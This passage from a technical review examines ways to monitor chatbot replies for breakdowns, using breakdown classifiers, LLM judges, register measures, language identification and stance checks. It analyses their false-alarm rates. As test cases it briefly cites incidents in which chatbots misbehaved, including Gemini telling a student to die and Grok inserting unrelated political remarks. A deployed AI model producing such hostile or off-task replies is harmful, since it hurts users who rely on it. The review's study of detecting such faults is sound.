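A more direct test for chatbots replaces one reply in a real conversation with a reply from another turn. The preprint *Bi-Predictability* describes an early form of such monitoring, using a measure based on how often tokens occur in the context, the response and the user's next prompt. It needs no embeddings or access to the model's internals. Over 4,500 turns between one "student" model and three "teacher" models, the measure reportedly detected every inserted contradiction, topic shift and non sequitur. The abstract doesn't give a false positive rate, which is needed to interpret this result because a program that flagged every turn would also have 100% recall.

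A later version of the same work is more cautious and drops that claim from its abstract. It covers 2,171 dialogues between people, 58 between a person and a language model, and 8 between language models. One of its two measures estimates how much a message helps determine the reply. When the researchers replaced a response with one from another turn and left the surrounding prompts unchanged, the measured contribution fell by 87 to 92%. They say they have not yet established how well the method would detect faults as they happen.

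A fall of that size shows that the measure responds strongly to misplaced replies. The 87 to 92% is how far the measure fell, not recall, which would be the share of swapped replies that crossed a threshold. Only 66 of the 2,237 dialogues, about 3%, involved a language model.

The method also cannot catch a reply before delivery, because it analyses a chain from prompt to response to next prompt, and the user sends the next prompt only after reading the response. It could help find a fault such as Anthropic's misrouted requests after replies have gone out, but it could not have stopped Gemini's message from reaching Reddy.

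## Classifiers and language models that judge a reply

Formula-based coherence scores each measure one property of a reply, such as whether it shares entities or meaning with the conversation, whereas people judge the reply as a whole. A classifier can learn to make this overall judgement from human-labelled turns, and a large language model can attempt it from written instructions alone. Researchers have tested both on the closely related task of detecting *dialogue breakdowns*, which are system turns after which the user cannot easily continue the conversation.

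### The breakdown task

*The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge*, by Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, describes the October 2015 competition that defined the task. A program reads a conversation up to and including a new system turn and decides whether that turn causes a breakdown. Like a monitor that checks a reply before delivery, it has no access to later turns. In the organisers' example, a chatbot says it's nice to go shopping alone and soon afterwards says it's fun to go with somebody.

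Human annotators imagine themselves as the user and give each system turn one of three labels:

- Not a breakdown: it is easy to continue the conversation.
- Possible breakdown: it is difficult to continue smoothly.
- Breakdown: it is difficult to continue.

Annotators' opinions vary so much that the organisers collect many votes on each turn. The first test set had 30 annotators per turn. In the fourth edition, English turns had 15 and Japanese turns had 15 or 30, according to *RSL19BD at DBDC4* (2019).

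Recent work turns these votes into a yes-or-no label by counting a turn as a breakdown if at least half of the annotators chose either "possible breakdown" or "breakdown". Suppose 13 of 30 annotators choose "not a breakdown", nine choose "possible breakdown" and eight choose "breakdown". The most common single label is "not a breakdown", but the merged label is "breakdown" because 17 of the 30 annotators saw some problem.

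This choice affects many turns. *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) reports that, of the 1,950 system turns in the fifth edition's English test set, 46% are not breakdowns by the most common label, but only 35% are not breakdowns after merging.

### A small model that checks every reply

Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, built a monitor for this task from Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. They trained it on labelled turns from the fifth competition, along with explanations of the labels that a larger model had written. Their proposed system handles each message in four steps:

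1. The chatbot writes a candidate reply, which the user does not see yet.
2. The monitor reads the conversation and the candidate. It produces a verdict (breakdown or not), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason.
3. If the verdict is "not a breakdown", or if the confidence is below a set threshold, the candidate goes to the user.
4. Otherwise a larger model writes a new reply, and the monitor checks that one too. The cycle can repeat a fixed number of times.

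When the monitor flags a reply with enough confidence, the larger model replaces it without reviewing the monitor's verdict. A false alarm therefore adds delay and expense, but the user still gets an answer. The design is weaker on missed breakdowns, because bad replies that the monitor accepts or flags with low confidence go to the user without reaching the larger model. A more capable judge might be most useful in those low-confidence cases.

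The threshold also depends on the monitor's confidence figure, which is only roughly accurate. Ghassel and colleagues compared this figure with the share of annotators who agreed, and reported a mean squared error of 4.9 on the English data. That error appears to be in hundredths, which would make the typical error about 22 percentage points.

The table shows the percentage of cases that each system judged correctly.

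| | English turns | Japanese turns | Service calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8B monitor | 81.5 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| The same model without the training | 73.2 | 65.0 | 60.2 |
| S2T2, the best earlier classifier | 77.9 | 76.7 | – |
| Best result from a larger model | 85.5 | 89.0 | 77.7 |

On English, the small monitor came within four points of the best larger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, which tied at 85.5%. Both scores come from a random tenth of the test set (about 200 turns), so each has a margin of error of about five points. On the full English set, the best larger model reached 84.0%. On Japanese, the monitor did worse than a specialised classifier from 2022. Ghassel and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of Japanese training data.

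The service calls come from BETOLD, a collection of 13,524 phone dialogues that the monitor had not trained on. To protect callers' privacy, the collection contains codes for what each speaker wanted and mentioned instead of their actual words. Each call has one label, which records whether the caller eventually hung up or went through to a person. About 33% of the calls failed in one of these ways, so a program that always predicted success would be right about 67% of the time, the same as the monitor. The monitor's other scores imply that it did detect roughly three quarters of the failed calls, but it also flagged more than a third of the successful ones.

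Ghassel and colleagues estimate that a 15-turn conversation costs about 2.1 cents with their design, 54% less than the 4.6 cents it would cost if the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, wrote every reply. Few operators would use the largest model for everything, though. The mid-sized chatbot in their example would cost 1.4 cents by itself, so adding the monitor and the rewrites raises its cost by about 54%. The monitor alone adds 31% because it rereads the whole conversation at every turn.

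### From accuracy to false alarms

An accuracy of 81.5% does not tell an operator how many good replies the monitor would hold back. The published scores contain enough information to work it out. Ghassel and colleagues report *F1*, which combines precision and recall into one number:

*F1* = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + errors)

*TP* is the share of all turns that are breakdowns and that the monitor flags, and "errors" is the share that it judges wrongly in either direction. On English, the errors are 18.5% of turns and the F1 for breakdowns is 0.862. Solving for *TP* gives

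*TP* = (0.862 × 0.185) / (2 × 0.138) = 0.578

Correctly flagged breakdowns make up 57.8% of the test set. The true share of breakdowns must therefore be at least 57.8%, and at most 76% if every error was a missed breakdown. Mayr and colleagues report 65.5%. The same calculation on two weaker models in Ghassel's results, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, puts the share between about 65% and 67%, which is good confirmation of that figure.

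The monitor missed bad turns amounting to 7.7% of all turns (65.5% − 57.8%). The remaining errors were false alarms, which made up 10.8% of all turns and occurred among the 34.5% that were good.

- Recall: 57.8 / 65.5 = 88%
- False positive rate: 10.8 / 34.5 = 31%

The monitor would have held back nearly a third of the acceptable replies. It flagged 69% of all turns in this test, while the cost estimate assumes that 10% go to the larger model.

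Mayr and colleagues built ChatChecker to test chatbots before release. Language models play the users, and another language model checks each chatbot turn for breakdowns. The checker's prompt lists 17 error types for conversation in general and nine for tasks such as booking a hotel. With GPT-4o as the judge, ChatChecker classified 66.9% of the English turns correctly. Flagging every turn would give 65.5% accuracy and a higher F1 score than ChatChecker's (0.79 versus 0.76).

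Mayr and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with a shorter prompt, taken from Ghassel's earlier work, that doesn't list error types. The list raised recall on English from 73% to 82%, but the precision figures imply that it also raised the false positive rate from about 50% to 62%. With the list, GPT-4o flagged more turns but was no better at telling good turns from bad.

The same judge did much better on Japanese, with 84% accuracy, 84% recall and a false positive rate of about 15%. It was worse at naming the type of error. In a separate set of 2,200 Japanese turns, its list of error types overlapped with the human list in only 53% of cases, so an operator could not rely on it to distinguish a reply that ignores the question from an ungrammatical one.

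The two papers report conflicting scores for GPT-4o, and the conflict is unexplained. With a short prompt and no examples, GPT-4o scored 81.4% on the English turns in Ghassel's tests and 65.2% in Mayr's. Both papers describe a set of the same size with the same proportion of breakdowns. The prompts are worded differently, but that seems too minor to explain a gap of sixteen points. The small monitor's score of 81.5% may therefore be too high, and checking it would require rerunning the comparison.

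### Disagreement among annotators

Part of the error in all these results comes from the labels. Higashinaka and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is how often two annotators agree, and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree if each chose labels at random in the observed proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the first test set, with the two breakdown labels merged, kappa was 0.27. About 63% of the votes were for some kind of breakdown, so *P*ₑ was 0.63² + 0.37² = 0.53. These values give a *P*ₒ of 0.66, so two annotators judging the same reply disagreed about a third of the time.

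The choice of annotators also matters. Dialogue researchers and their collaborators labelled an earlier set of conversations, and 41% of their votes were for some kind of breakdown, compared with 63% of votes from members of the public on the test set. The conversations were different, which may explain some of the gap, but Higashinaka and colleagues suspect that researchers, who have some idea how such a system behaves, judge it differently. The researchers and their collaborators also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.40. A company that used its own engineers to label replies could end up with a monitor that its customers find too lenient.

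A program cannot be reliably right about a turn on which 30 annotators split 16 to 14. This is less of a problem for abrupt incoherent turns, because nearly everyone should agree about a turn like Grok Lite's gibberish reply to a request for a PDF. It would be more informative to measure recall on the turns that at least 90% of annotators called breakdowns, and the false positive rate on the turns that at least 90% called fine. Both would probably be much better than the averages.

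### Why the figures do not carry over to real traffic

In the competition data, breakdowns are at least as common as good turns. The third edition's English test set was similar to the fifth's, with 39.4% breakdowns and 22.8% possible breakdowns in 2,000 turns, according to *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020). Organisers had good reason to want many examples of each kind. But a modern chatbot breaks down completely in perhaps one turn in a thousand or fewer, and a detector's precision falls as breakdowns become rarer.

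*Multimodal Contextual Dialogue Breakdown Detection for Conversational AI Models* (Miah, Schnaithmann and colleagues, 2024) comes much closer to working conditions. It uses recordings from Infinitus Systems, whose AI agent phones insurers to check what a patient's policy covers. The researchers labelled the turns at which a human had to step in. Their test set has 170 calls and 17,690 turns, and the reported percentages are consistent with exactly one intervention per call, or about 1% of turns.

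Their best model used both the words and the sound of the call, and was trained on 1,181 calls of the same kind. It caught 124 of the 170 breakdowns and raised 64 false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.4%. A model that used only text caught 89 and raised about 50. Gemini Pro, a general language model given a few examples instead of full training, did far worse, with a best F1 of 0.40 against 0.69 for the best model.

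The table shows what would happen to each detector's precision if one turn in a thousand were bad and nothing else changed.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in its own test | Precision at 1 bad turn in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghassel and colleagues, English | 88% | 31% | 84% | 0.3% |
| Mayr and colleagues, GPT-4o, English | 82% | 62% | 72% | 0.1% |
| Mayr and colleagues, GPT-4o, Japanese | 84% | 15% | 83% | 0.5% |
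| Miah and colleagues, phone calls | 73% | 0.4% | 66% | 17% |

The first three detectors would be useless at that base rate because they would raise hundreds of false alarms for every real fault. Only the last would be practical, and it works because it was trained on more than 120,000 turns from the same business. Most of its breakdowns were also problems other than incoherence, such as the agent going silent, interrupting or skipping a required question.

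However, assuming that nothing else changes overstates the false positives. The English turns in the fourth edition came from IRIS and six anonymous chatbots from another competition, all older than ChatGPT. In the fifth edition, the average English reply was nine words long. Many of the "good" turns in such data are only just good, with 40% of annotators unhappy, so flagging them is only a small error. A judge should wrongly flag fewer replies from a current model.

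ChatChecker's own trials support this. Mayr and colleagues ran their detector on a GPT-4o-based assistant that helps people set goals. With ordinary simulated users, the detector flagged about 3% of turns. Even if every flag was wrong, its false positive rate there was at most about 3%, compared with 62% on the old English data. The detector flagged 25% of turns from a booking chatbot that kept losing track of what the user wanted.

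A false positive rate of 3% is still high for a service with one bad turn in a thousand, because it would mean about thirty false alarms for each bad turn. But the rate evidently depends on both the detector and the chatbot, so an operator has to measure it on the chatbot's own ordinary replies. This requires a few thousand turns and someone to read the flagged ones, but no examples of breakdowns.

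Recall may be lower on real traffic. A nine-word reply can be judged odd or not as a whole, but a current chatbot may write 300 sensible words and then veer off topic, as Grok did in its answer about HBO. None of the recall figures in the table measures how often that kind of failure is caught.

### Newer models as judges

Language models have improved as judges since GPT-4o. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) compared several of them with 12 people who rated 37 conversations. GPT-5 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini both reached a kappa of 0.68 with the human ratings, slightly above the 0.65 between humans, while GPT-4o reached 0.57. When the task was to pass or fail a conversation, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.97 and people had 0.94. These are strong results, but the sample is small, and a judge of a finished conversation can see the turns that followed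 a reply, which a monitor checking that reply before delivery cannot.

A large model may also be unnecessary. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to predict during a conversation whether it would fail. The program converts the conversation so far into an embedding and gives each turn a risk score and a weight. It learns both only from whether past conversations failed, so nobody has to label individual turns. On the BETOLD calls it reached 79.7% accuracy, two points above the best larger model in Ghassel's tests, although the two papers may have divided the data differently. Each decision cost at least a thousand times less than asking GPT-5.2 and was 30 to 100 times faster.

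Baidya and colleagues also had three language models rate how relevant each turn in the failed conversations was to the failure. In BETOLD, only 5.4% of turns were rated highly relevant, and the first came on average 84% of the way through the call. A monitor trained with every turn of a failed conversation labeled as bad would therefore learn mostly from mislabeled turns.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) makes the most direct use of a strong model to look for non-sequiturs, although the study was designed to test whether chatbots notice signs of distress. Its simulated user followed a fixed script and could not react to the chatbot, so some of the user's messages might not have made sense. To check, the researchers had Claude Fable 5 read 30 conversations containing 750 user turns and mark any turn that a cooperative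 reader would find jarring or mildly odd. It flagged 55, or 7%. The first author reviewed them and judged that none was jarring enough to affect the conversation.

All 55 flags would have been false alarms for a monitor meant to stop only serious breaks. This is partly because the instructions asked for mild cases too and told the model to include borderline ones. A narrower prompt would have produced fewer flags. The model was also checking the user's turns, where abrupt changes of subject are normal. Since the 750 turns apparently contained no serious break, we can't tell from this exercise whether Claude would have caught one.

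### Scoring fluency and relevance separately

Under Ghassel's prompt, the judge gives one verdict on whether a reply is "incoherent, irrelevant, or so disruptive" that the user can't continue smoothly. These are different faults, and a single verdict doesn't distinguish them. The table gives the ratings a competent judge would probably assign to replies from the known incidents.

| Reply | Fluency | Relevance |
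|---|---|---|
| Grok Lite's gibberish in response to a request for a PDF | Low | Low |
| Grok's remarks on South Africa in response to a baseball question | High | Low |
| ChatGPT's advice to a cook about a "fruition morsel" | Low | Fairly high |
| Gemini's threat to a student | High | Uncertain |

Averaging the two scores would give Grok's baseball answer and ChatGPT's cooking advice about the same middling score, making them hard to tell from a dull but acceptable reply. If the scores are kept separate, a low value on either is enough to raise an alarm. Separate scores also help to find the cause, since a run of replies with low fluency suggests faulty computation, while fluent replies that keep missing the question suggest that someone has changed the prompt. Gemini's threat could pass both tests, so stance needs a separate check.

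In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) rated fluency separately from relevance in voice models that listen and speak at the same time. After several minutes, these models tend to fall into repetition, silence or gibberish such as "core offensive of the core the good blue". Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each minute of speech from 1 to 5 in two separate requests, one for whether it was fluent and made sense and the other for whether it suited what the other speaker had said. Only the relevance request included the other speaker's words, so an odd question could not lower the fluency score.

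For the third request, the judge had to decide only whether the minute was gibberish, without counting off-topic replies, repetition or factual errors. Kim and colleagues tested this label on 40 recordings with eight human listeners. The majority of listeners heard gibberish in all 20 recordings that Gemini had called gibberish and in four of the 20 that it had passed, so Gemini agreed with them on 36. Its kappa with the majority was 0.80, and the average between pairs of listeners was 0.76. That is far above the 0.27 for breakdowns, which suggests that people and models judge obvious nonsense much more consistently than they judge whether a conversation can go on.

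The sample is small, and the researchers chose it so that Gemini had labeled half of it gibberish. Even if only 86% of Gemini's flags were right in general, all 20 flags in a set of 20 would be right about one time in twenty. The listeners heard the audio, while Gemini read a transcript.

Kim and colleagues had good reason to use a judge for this instead of perplexity, which, like average surprisal, misses repetition. When they scored transcripts with GPT-2, a friendly greeting had a perplexity of 69, while a string made up mostly of the word "a" had a perplexity of 4.5. No perplexity threshold separated the gibberish from the rest across 2,750 minutes of speech.

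A judge that gives separate scores should give evidence for each one. In their study of distress, Peart and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the chatbots' replies by answering four yes-or-no questions. For each "yes", it had to quote the exact words in the reply that justified the answer; otherwise the answer was "no". A monitor could apply the same rule to fluency by requiring the judge to quote the broken passage, and a program could then check that the quote appears in the reply. The rule is harder to apply to relevance, because the problem is often something the reply leaves out, which the judge can't quote.

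## Changes of register and language

A reply can be fluent and relevant but still sound wrong for the conversation. A chatbot that has been discussing recipes casually might suddenly write in the style of a contract or switch to Portuguese. Linguists measure register by counting grammatical features, which takes a fair amount of text. Changes of language are easier to detect because a program can usually identify a language from one sentence.

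### Biber's dimensions

In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber counted 67 grammatical features in texts from 23 registers. The frequencies of many features varied together. For example, texts with many contractions also tended to have many second-person pronouns and short words. Biber grouped such features into six dimensions. The table uses the labels in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* by Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) and adds some typical features. A nominalisation is a noun made from a verb or adjective, such as "development".

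| Dimension | One end | Other end | Typical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | Contractions and "you"; long words and nouns at the other end |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, "he" and "she" |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Situation-dependent reference | Nominalisations; "here" and "now" at the other end |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral | "Should", "will", infinitives |
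| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives, "therefore" |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Integrated | "That" clauses, "this" and "those" |

To score a text, a program labels each word's part of speech and counts each feature per hundred words, as in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025). It then converts each rate into standard deviations above or below the average of a reference collection. For each dimension, it adds the values for features at one end and subtracts those for features at the other.

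Suppose a simplified formal-to-chatty dimension has only three features. In the reference collection, contractions and second-person pronouns each average 1 per hundred words, nominalisations average 2, and all three have a standard deviation of 1. A reply with 4 contractions, 4 second-person pronouns and 1 nominalisation per hundred words scores (4 − 1) + (4 − 1) − (1 − 2) = 7. A reply with rates of 1, 1 and 3 scores 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

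A monitor can compare such a score with the model's earlier replies in the same conversation. Here are some invented scores on the chatty dimension and a narrative one:

| Reply | Chatty | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | −1 |
| Average of replies 1–5 | 5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 1 |
| New reply | −1 | 4 |

The distance of the new reply is

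*D* = √ Σ ((*x* − *m*) / *s*)²

where *x* is its score on a dimension, *m* is the average of the earlier replies and *s* is their standard deviation. The new reply is (−1 − 5)/2 = −3 standard deviations away on the chatty dimension and (4 − 0)/1 = 4 on the narrative one, so *D* = √(9 + 16) = 5.

Five replies are too few to estimate the standard deviation *s* well. Even if the scores followed a bell curve, about 5% of ordinary replies would land three or more estimated standard deviations from the average *m* on any one dimension. Estimating *s* from thousands of other conversations, and only *m* from this one, would reduce that to about 0.6%. The first reply in a conversation has no earlier replies to be compared with, so the monitor has to compare it with the chatbot's typical replies to other users.

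Short replies are a bigger problem because they contain too few words for stable feature counts. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum at 400 tokens, or somewhat over 300 words, and Grok's posts on X often have no more than about 75. If a chatbot uses one contraction per hundred words on average, a 50-word reply will usually contain none or one, so its measured rate will usually be 0 or 2 per hundred words.

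### The register of language models

Nieth and colleagues compared seven open models with human writers in five registers: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news. They gave each model a description of the situation and collected 600 texts per register. In every register, each model's texts differed more from the human texts than two samples of human texts differed from each other. The models consistently used longer words and, with few exceptions, more nominalisations and more clauses with a present participle, such as "opening the door, she …". The models' conversations were less involved than real ones.

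A chatbot's own replies are a better baseline for a monitor than human writing, because even its ordinary replies differ from human writing. The models' texts also varied less than human texts in four of the five registers, so a break should stand out more in those registers. The exception was conversation, the register closest to chat.

Milička and colleagues gave 16 models the first 500 words of a human text and had them continue in the same style. Most models drifted towards informational writing and explicit reference. The human texts also drifted, scoring on average 1.5 points lower on the involved dimension in their later parts than in their openings. A monitor has to allow for at least that much drift in a good conversation.

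Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 had no systematic effect on these scores. The system prompt mattered much more. With the long prompt that ChatGPT once used, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more like later GPT-4 models than like itself with a short prompt. An operator who rewrites the system prompt should therefore measure the baseline again. A sudden shift in register across all traffic might also indicate an unapproved prompt change.

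Turn-by-turn evidence comes mainly from speech. In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) asked five voice models at the start of a conversation to maintain a speaking style, such as a sad tone or an Indian accent. A program checked each of the next four replies. GPT-4o mini's success rate at sounding sad was on average 65 percentage points lower in the later turns than in the first. Cheerful or neutral voices and North American accents lasted much better, probably because they were the models' defaults.

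Tone of voice differs from grammar, so this is only suggestive for text. If text behaves the same way, a chatbot's default register should be stable and a requested one should fade within a few turns. A monitor that used the first reply as its baseline would then flag chatbots for returning to their default register. Chatbots can also break character outright. In *RoleFUZZER* (2026), Ghate, Saxon and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 did so as a game villain when simulated users put pressure on the role.

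### Finding the point where the style changes

Finding where a reply like Grok's HBO answer goes off course resembles a problem in authorship analysis, finding the sentence where one author stops and another begins. PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, has run competitions on this problem since 2016 (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of PAN 2026*). In the current version, a program detects whether the author changes between each pair of neighbouring sentences.

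The 2025 documents consist of sentences from Reddit discussions. In the easy set the topic often changes with the author, while in the hard set all the sentences are on one topic and similar in style. The score is the average of the F1 for boundaries with an author change and the F1 for boundaries without one. *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025* (Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues, 2025) gives the official results, and *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (Sung, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives newer ones.

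| Test set | Always answering "no change" | Best score in the 2025 competition | Sung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 easy | 0.439 | 0.959 | 0.958 |
| 2025 medium | 0.440 | 0.825 | 0.858 |
| 2025 hard | 0.453 | 0.830 | 0.844 |
| 2026 easy | – | – | 1.000 |
| 2026 medium | – | – | 0.718 |
| 2026 hard | – | – | 0.769 |

The 2026 documents come from fan fiction. Sung and colleagues had about ten times as many sentences to train on, yet their scores fell on the medium and hard sets. The real drop may be larger, because they tuned their system on the same 2026 texts they report scores for. They suspect that programs had been relying on a shortcut in the Reddit data, where a new commenter often begins with "Exactly" or "Yeah".

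The results of trivial programs imply that the author changes at about 22% of boundaries in the 2025 easy set and 17% in the hard set. If misses and false alarms are equally common, Sung's scores correspond to a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 2% at each boundary in the easy set, and a recall of 74% and a false positive rate of 5% in the hard set. A 20-sentence reply has 19 boundaries, so if errors were independent and occurred at the hard-set rate, about 65% of good replies would trigger at least one false alarm.

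These learned measures need much less text than Biber's dimensions. Sentences average about 19 words in the 2025 data and 28 in the 2026 data, so a decision based on two sentences uses roughly 40 to 55 words. Giving the program several sentences on each side helped only a little, raising the score of Sung's main single model on the 2026 medium set from 0.682 to 0.707. In 2024, when PAN used whole paragraphs, the best scores were 0.991, 0.887 and 0.863.

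Chatbots write many step-by-step instructions, and these were the hardest texts in a separate test by Sung and colleagues. Their best F1 was 0.69 on instructions and 0.91 on posts from science and technology forums. Instructions follow a standard form that leaves little room for personal style.

The competition results may understate what the newest models can do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored only 0.661 on the 2025 hard set, but *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports much stronger abilities in a related task. It is unclear how well these results apply to chatbots, because a broken reply comes from the same model as the good replies before it and may keep that model's style. The high scores on the easy sets also depend heavily on changes of topic, which a monitor can measure more directly with embeddings.

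### Identifying the script and the language

The simplest test for a change of language is to check the script. Unicode assigns each script its own ranges of character numbers, so a few lines of code can find a Chinese character in an English reply almost without error. This check cannot distinguish Spanish from English, because both use the Latin alphabet.

Separating those requires a language identifier, a classifier trained on texts in known languages. In *MixLID*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared their own identifier with older ones. The table gives the percentage that three of the tools identified correctly. The sentence tests covered somewhat different languages for each tool.

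| Tool | Clean sentences | Web text | Single words in mixed-language text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLD3 | 97.4 | 90.3 | 54.6 |
| Polyglot Tagger | 99.5 | 95.4 | 71.6 |
| MixLID | 99.8–99.9 | 96.7–97.7 | 93.2 |

MixLID leads on single words partly because its training included texts from the same mixed-language collection. On another mixed-language collection, its lead over Polyglot Tagger was smaller, at 94.5% to 85.6%.

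A single word gives a language identifier very little evidence. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) found that GlotLID, a widely used tool, assigned the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for sentences and 0.31 for single words. The tool also labelled the informal English line "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. Short texts are difficult partly because some are valid in more than one language, as *OpenLID-v3* (2026) notes. The reply "No" could be English, Spanish or Italian.

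Names also cause errors. *OpenLID-v3* warns that language identifiers may learn to associate a name with the language it appears in most often, so an English sentence full of Polish surnames might be identified as Polish. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, list other cases where mixing languages is normal: program code with Chinese comments, product names such as "iPhone", and explanations of foreign phrases for language learners. Mixing is also normal in quotations.

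Users who mix languages are harder to accommodate. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) found that language identifiers that do well on clean text struggle with informal and mixed-language writing, which is how many people write in chats. For these users, a monitor could accept any language they have written in or asked for, instead of choosing one.

The amount of text checked at once also matters. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) measures the problem for tokens, lines and whole replies. A check on the whole reply can miss one foreign sentence in a long answer. The usual research measure, which *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) calls the line-level pass rate, is the share of replies in which every line is in the intended language. One misidentified line is enough to fail a reply, so if an identifier correctly identifies the language of 98% of lines and its errors are independent, it will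 wrongly fail about 18% of good ten-line replies.

A practical monitor would ignore code, quotations and names, and would raise an alarm only when at least a full sentence was in an unexpected language. It would therefore miss ChatGPT's "crystal clear como l'eau", where the stray words appeared inside an English sentence. Catching such words requires a tool that checks the language of each word, which would raise more false alarms.

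### How often models use the wrong language

Zhang and colleagues had commercial models translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They kept only sentences whose reference translation had no Latin letters, so any Latin letters in the output were probably mistakes. The table gives the percentage of translations with at least one stray character.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese | Latin |
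|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 0.18 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Doubao 1.6 | 0.99 | 1.74 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27 | 5.07 |

All the percentages are consistent with a test of about 2,820 translations per model, which would make Gemini's 0.04% a single reply. These are 2025 models, and newer versions may do better. The figures count even a single foreign character as a failure, so replies that switch language completely must be rarer. But the test could not detect a switch between two languages that use the same script.

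Making the model's choice of tokens less random hardly helps. When Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, always chose the most probable token, stray Chinese and Japanese still appeared in 4.2% of translations, down from 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues found that when a token from another language was among the candidates, it was the most probable one 57% of the time. A token from the right language was nearly always in the top three.

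They therefore built a small network that predicts which scripts are acceptable before each token and blocks the rest. In the same model, the network reduced stray Chinese and Japanese to 0.1% and stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%, with almost no loss of translation quality. But it also blocked some legitimate mixing. In translations where human annotators had judged the English words natural, the network would have allowed only 87% of them. Blocking suits stray characters because discarding a whole reply over one would be wasteful.

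### Which breaks these measures would catch

A reply entirely in the wrong language is the easiest break to catch, and if the script is wrong too, the check takes almost no computation. But the gibberish from Grok Lite consisted mostly of common English words, so a language identifier might well label it English. In a long reply, its counts of grammatical features would be far from normal, but surprisal can detect the problem within a sentence or two.

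Register measures would probably miss Grok's remarks about South Africa. Grok's usual posts on X have a similar explanatory style and cite facts, so the subject changed much more than the style. A style-change program might find where the HBO answer turned to South Africa, though mainly because the topic changed.

Gemini's threat is a more promising case. The sentence that begins "You are not special" has three second-person pronouns in 13 words, or 23 per hundred, while a homework answer about ageing might have none. That difference is large enough to show up even in a short message, so Biber's involved dimension could detect a reply that measures of coherence and topic might miss. But a chatbot makes the same shift when it stops explaining and starts to comfort an upset user. "You are not alone, you are not weak, and you are not forgotten" has the same grammar as the threat and differs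 only in its attitude towards the user.

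## Changes of stance and sudden hostility

A chatbot can reverse its position on a claim, for example by calling a medicine safe in one reply and dangerous in the next. Its attitude towards the user can also change, as when Gemini went from helping a student with homework to telling the student to die. These changes need separate measures because either can occur without the other.

### Classifying a position

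A stance classifier takes a text and a target, such as a person, a policy or a claim, and labels the text's attitude to the target. In a typical prompt, from *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025), a language model is given the target and a social media post and must answer with one word, FAVOR or AGAINST. For the target "early retirement" and the text "Stopping work at 55 ruins most people's finances", the right answer is AGAINST.

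Users can raise any subject, so a monitor would mostly have to detect stances on targets its classifier never saw in training, a task called zero-shot stance detection. Conventional classifiers tend to do poorly at it, according to *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025). *MSME* (2025) attributes the difficulty to scarce labelled data, differences between domains, and indirect expression such as irony and rhetorical questions. Large language models have improved performance. *Towards Transparent Stance Detection* (Upadhyaya, Nejdl and Fisichella, 2025) reports that its method, which weighs possible reasons for each stance, still generalises when trained on a tenth of the usual data.

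A monitor that compares the stance of two turns can raise a false alarm if the classifier mislabels either one. Suppose a classifier with two labels is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent. If the chatbot never changes its position, the two turns will still get different labels 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. At 95% accuracy, the figure is 9.5%. Errors on the same topic probably tend to coincide, which would lower both figures, but a forced choice between FAVOR and AGAINST adds false alarms because neutral explanations get an arbitrary label. A monitor could skip texts on which the classifier is unsure, but *SICI* (2026) warns that using a model's own uncertainty to measure difficulty can be circular.

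The monitor also has to identify the target, because it has no advance information about which claims in a long reply the chatbot will later reverse.

### Contradictions with earlier turns

Contradiction detection avoids this problem by comparing statements directly. The usual method is natural language inference, in which a classifier labels one sentence as entailing another, contradicting it or doing neither. For example, "The fund lost money in May" contradicts "The fund has never had a losing month".

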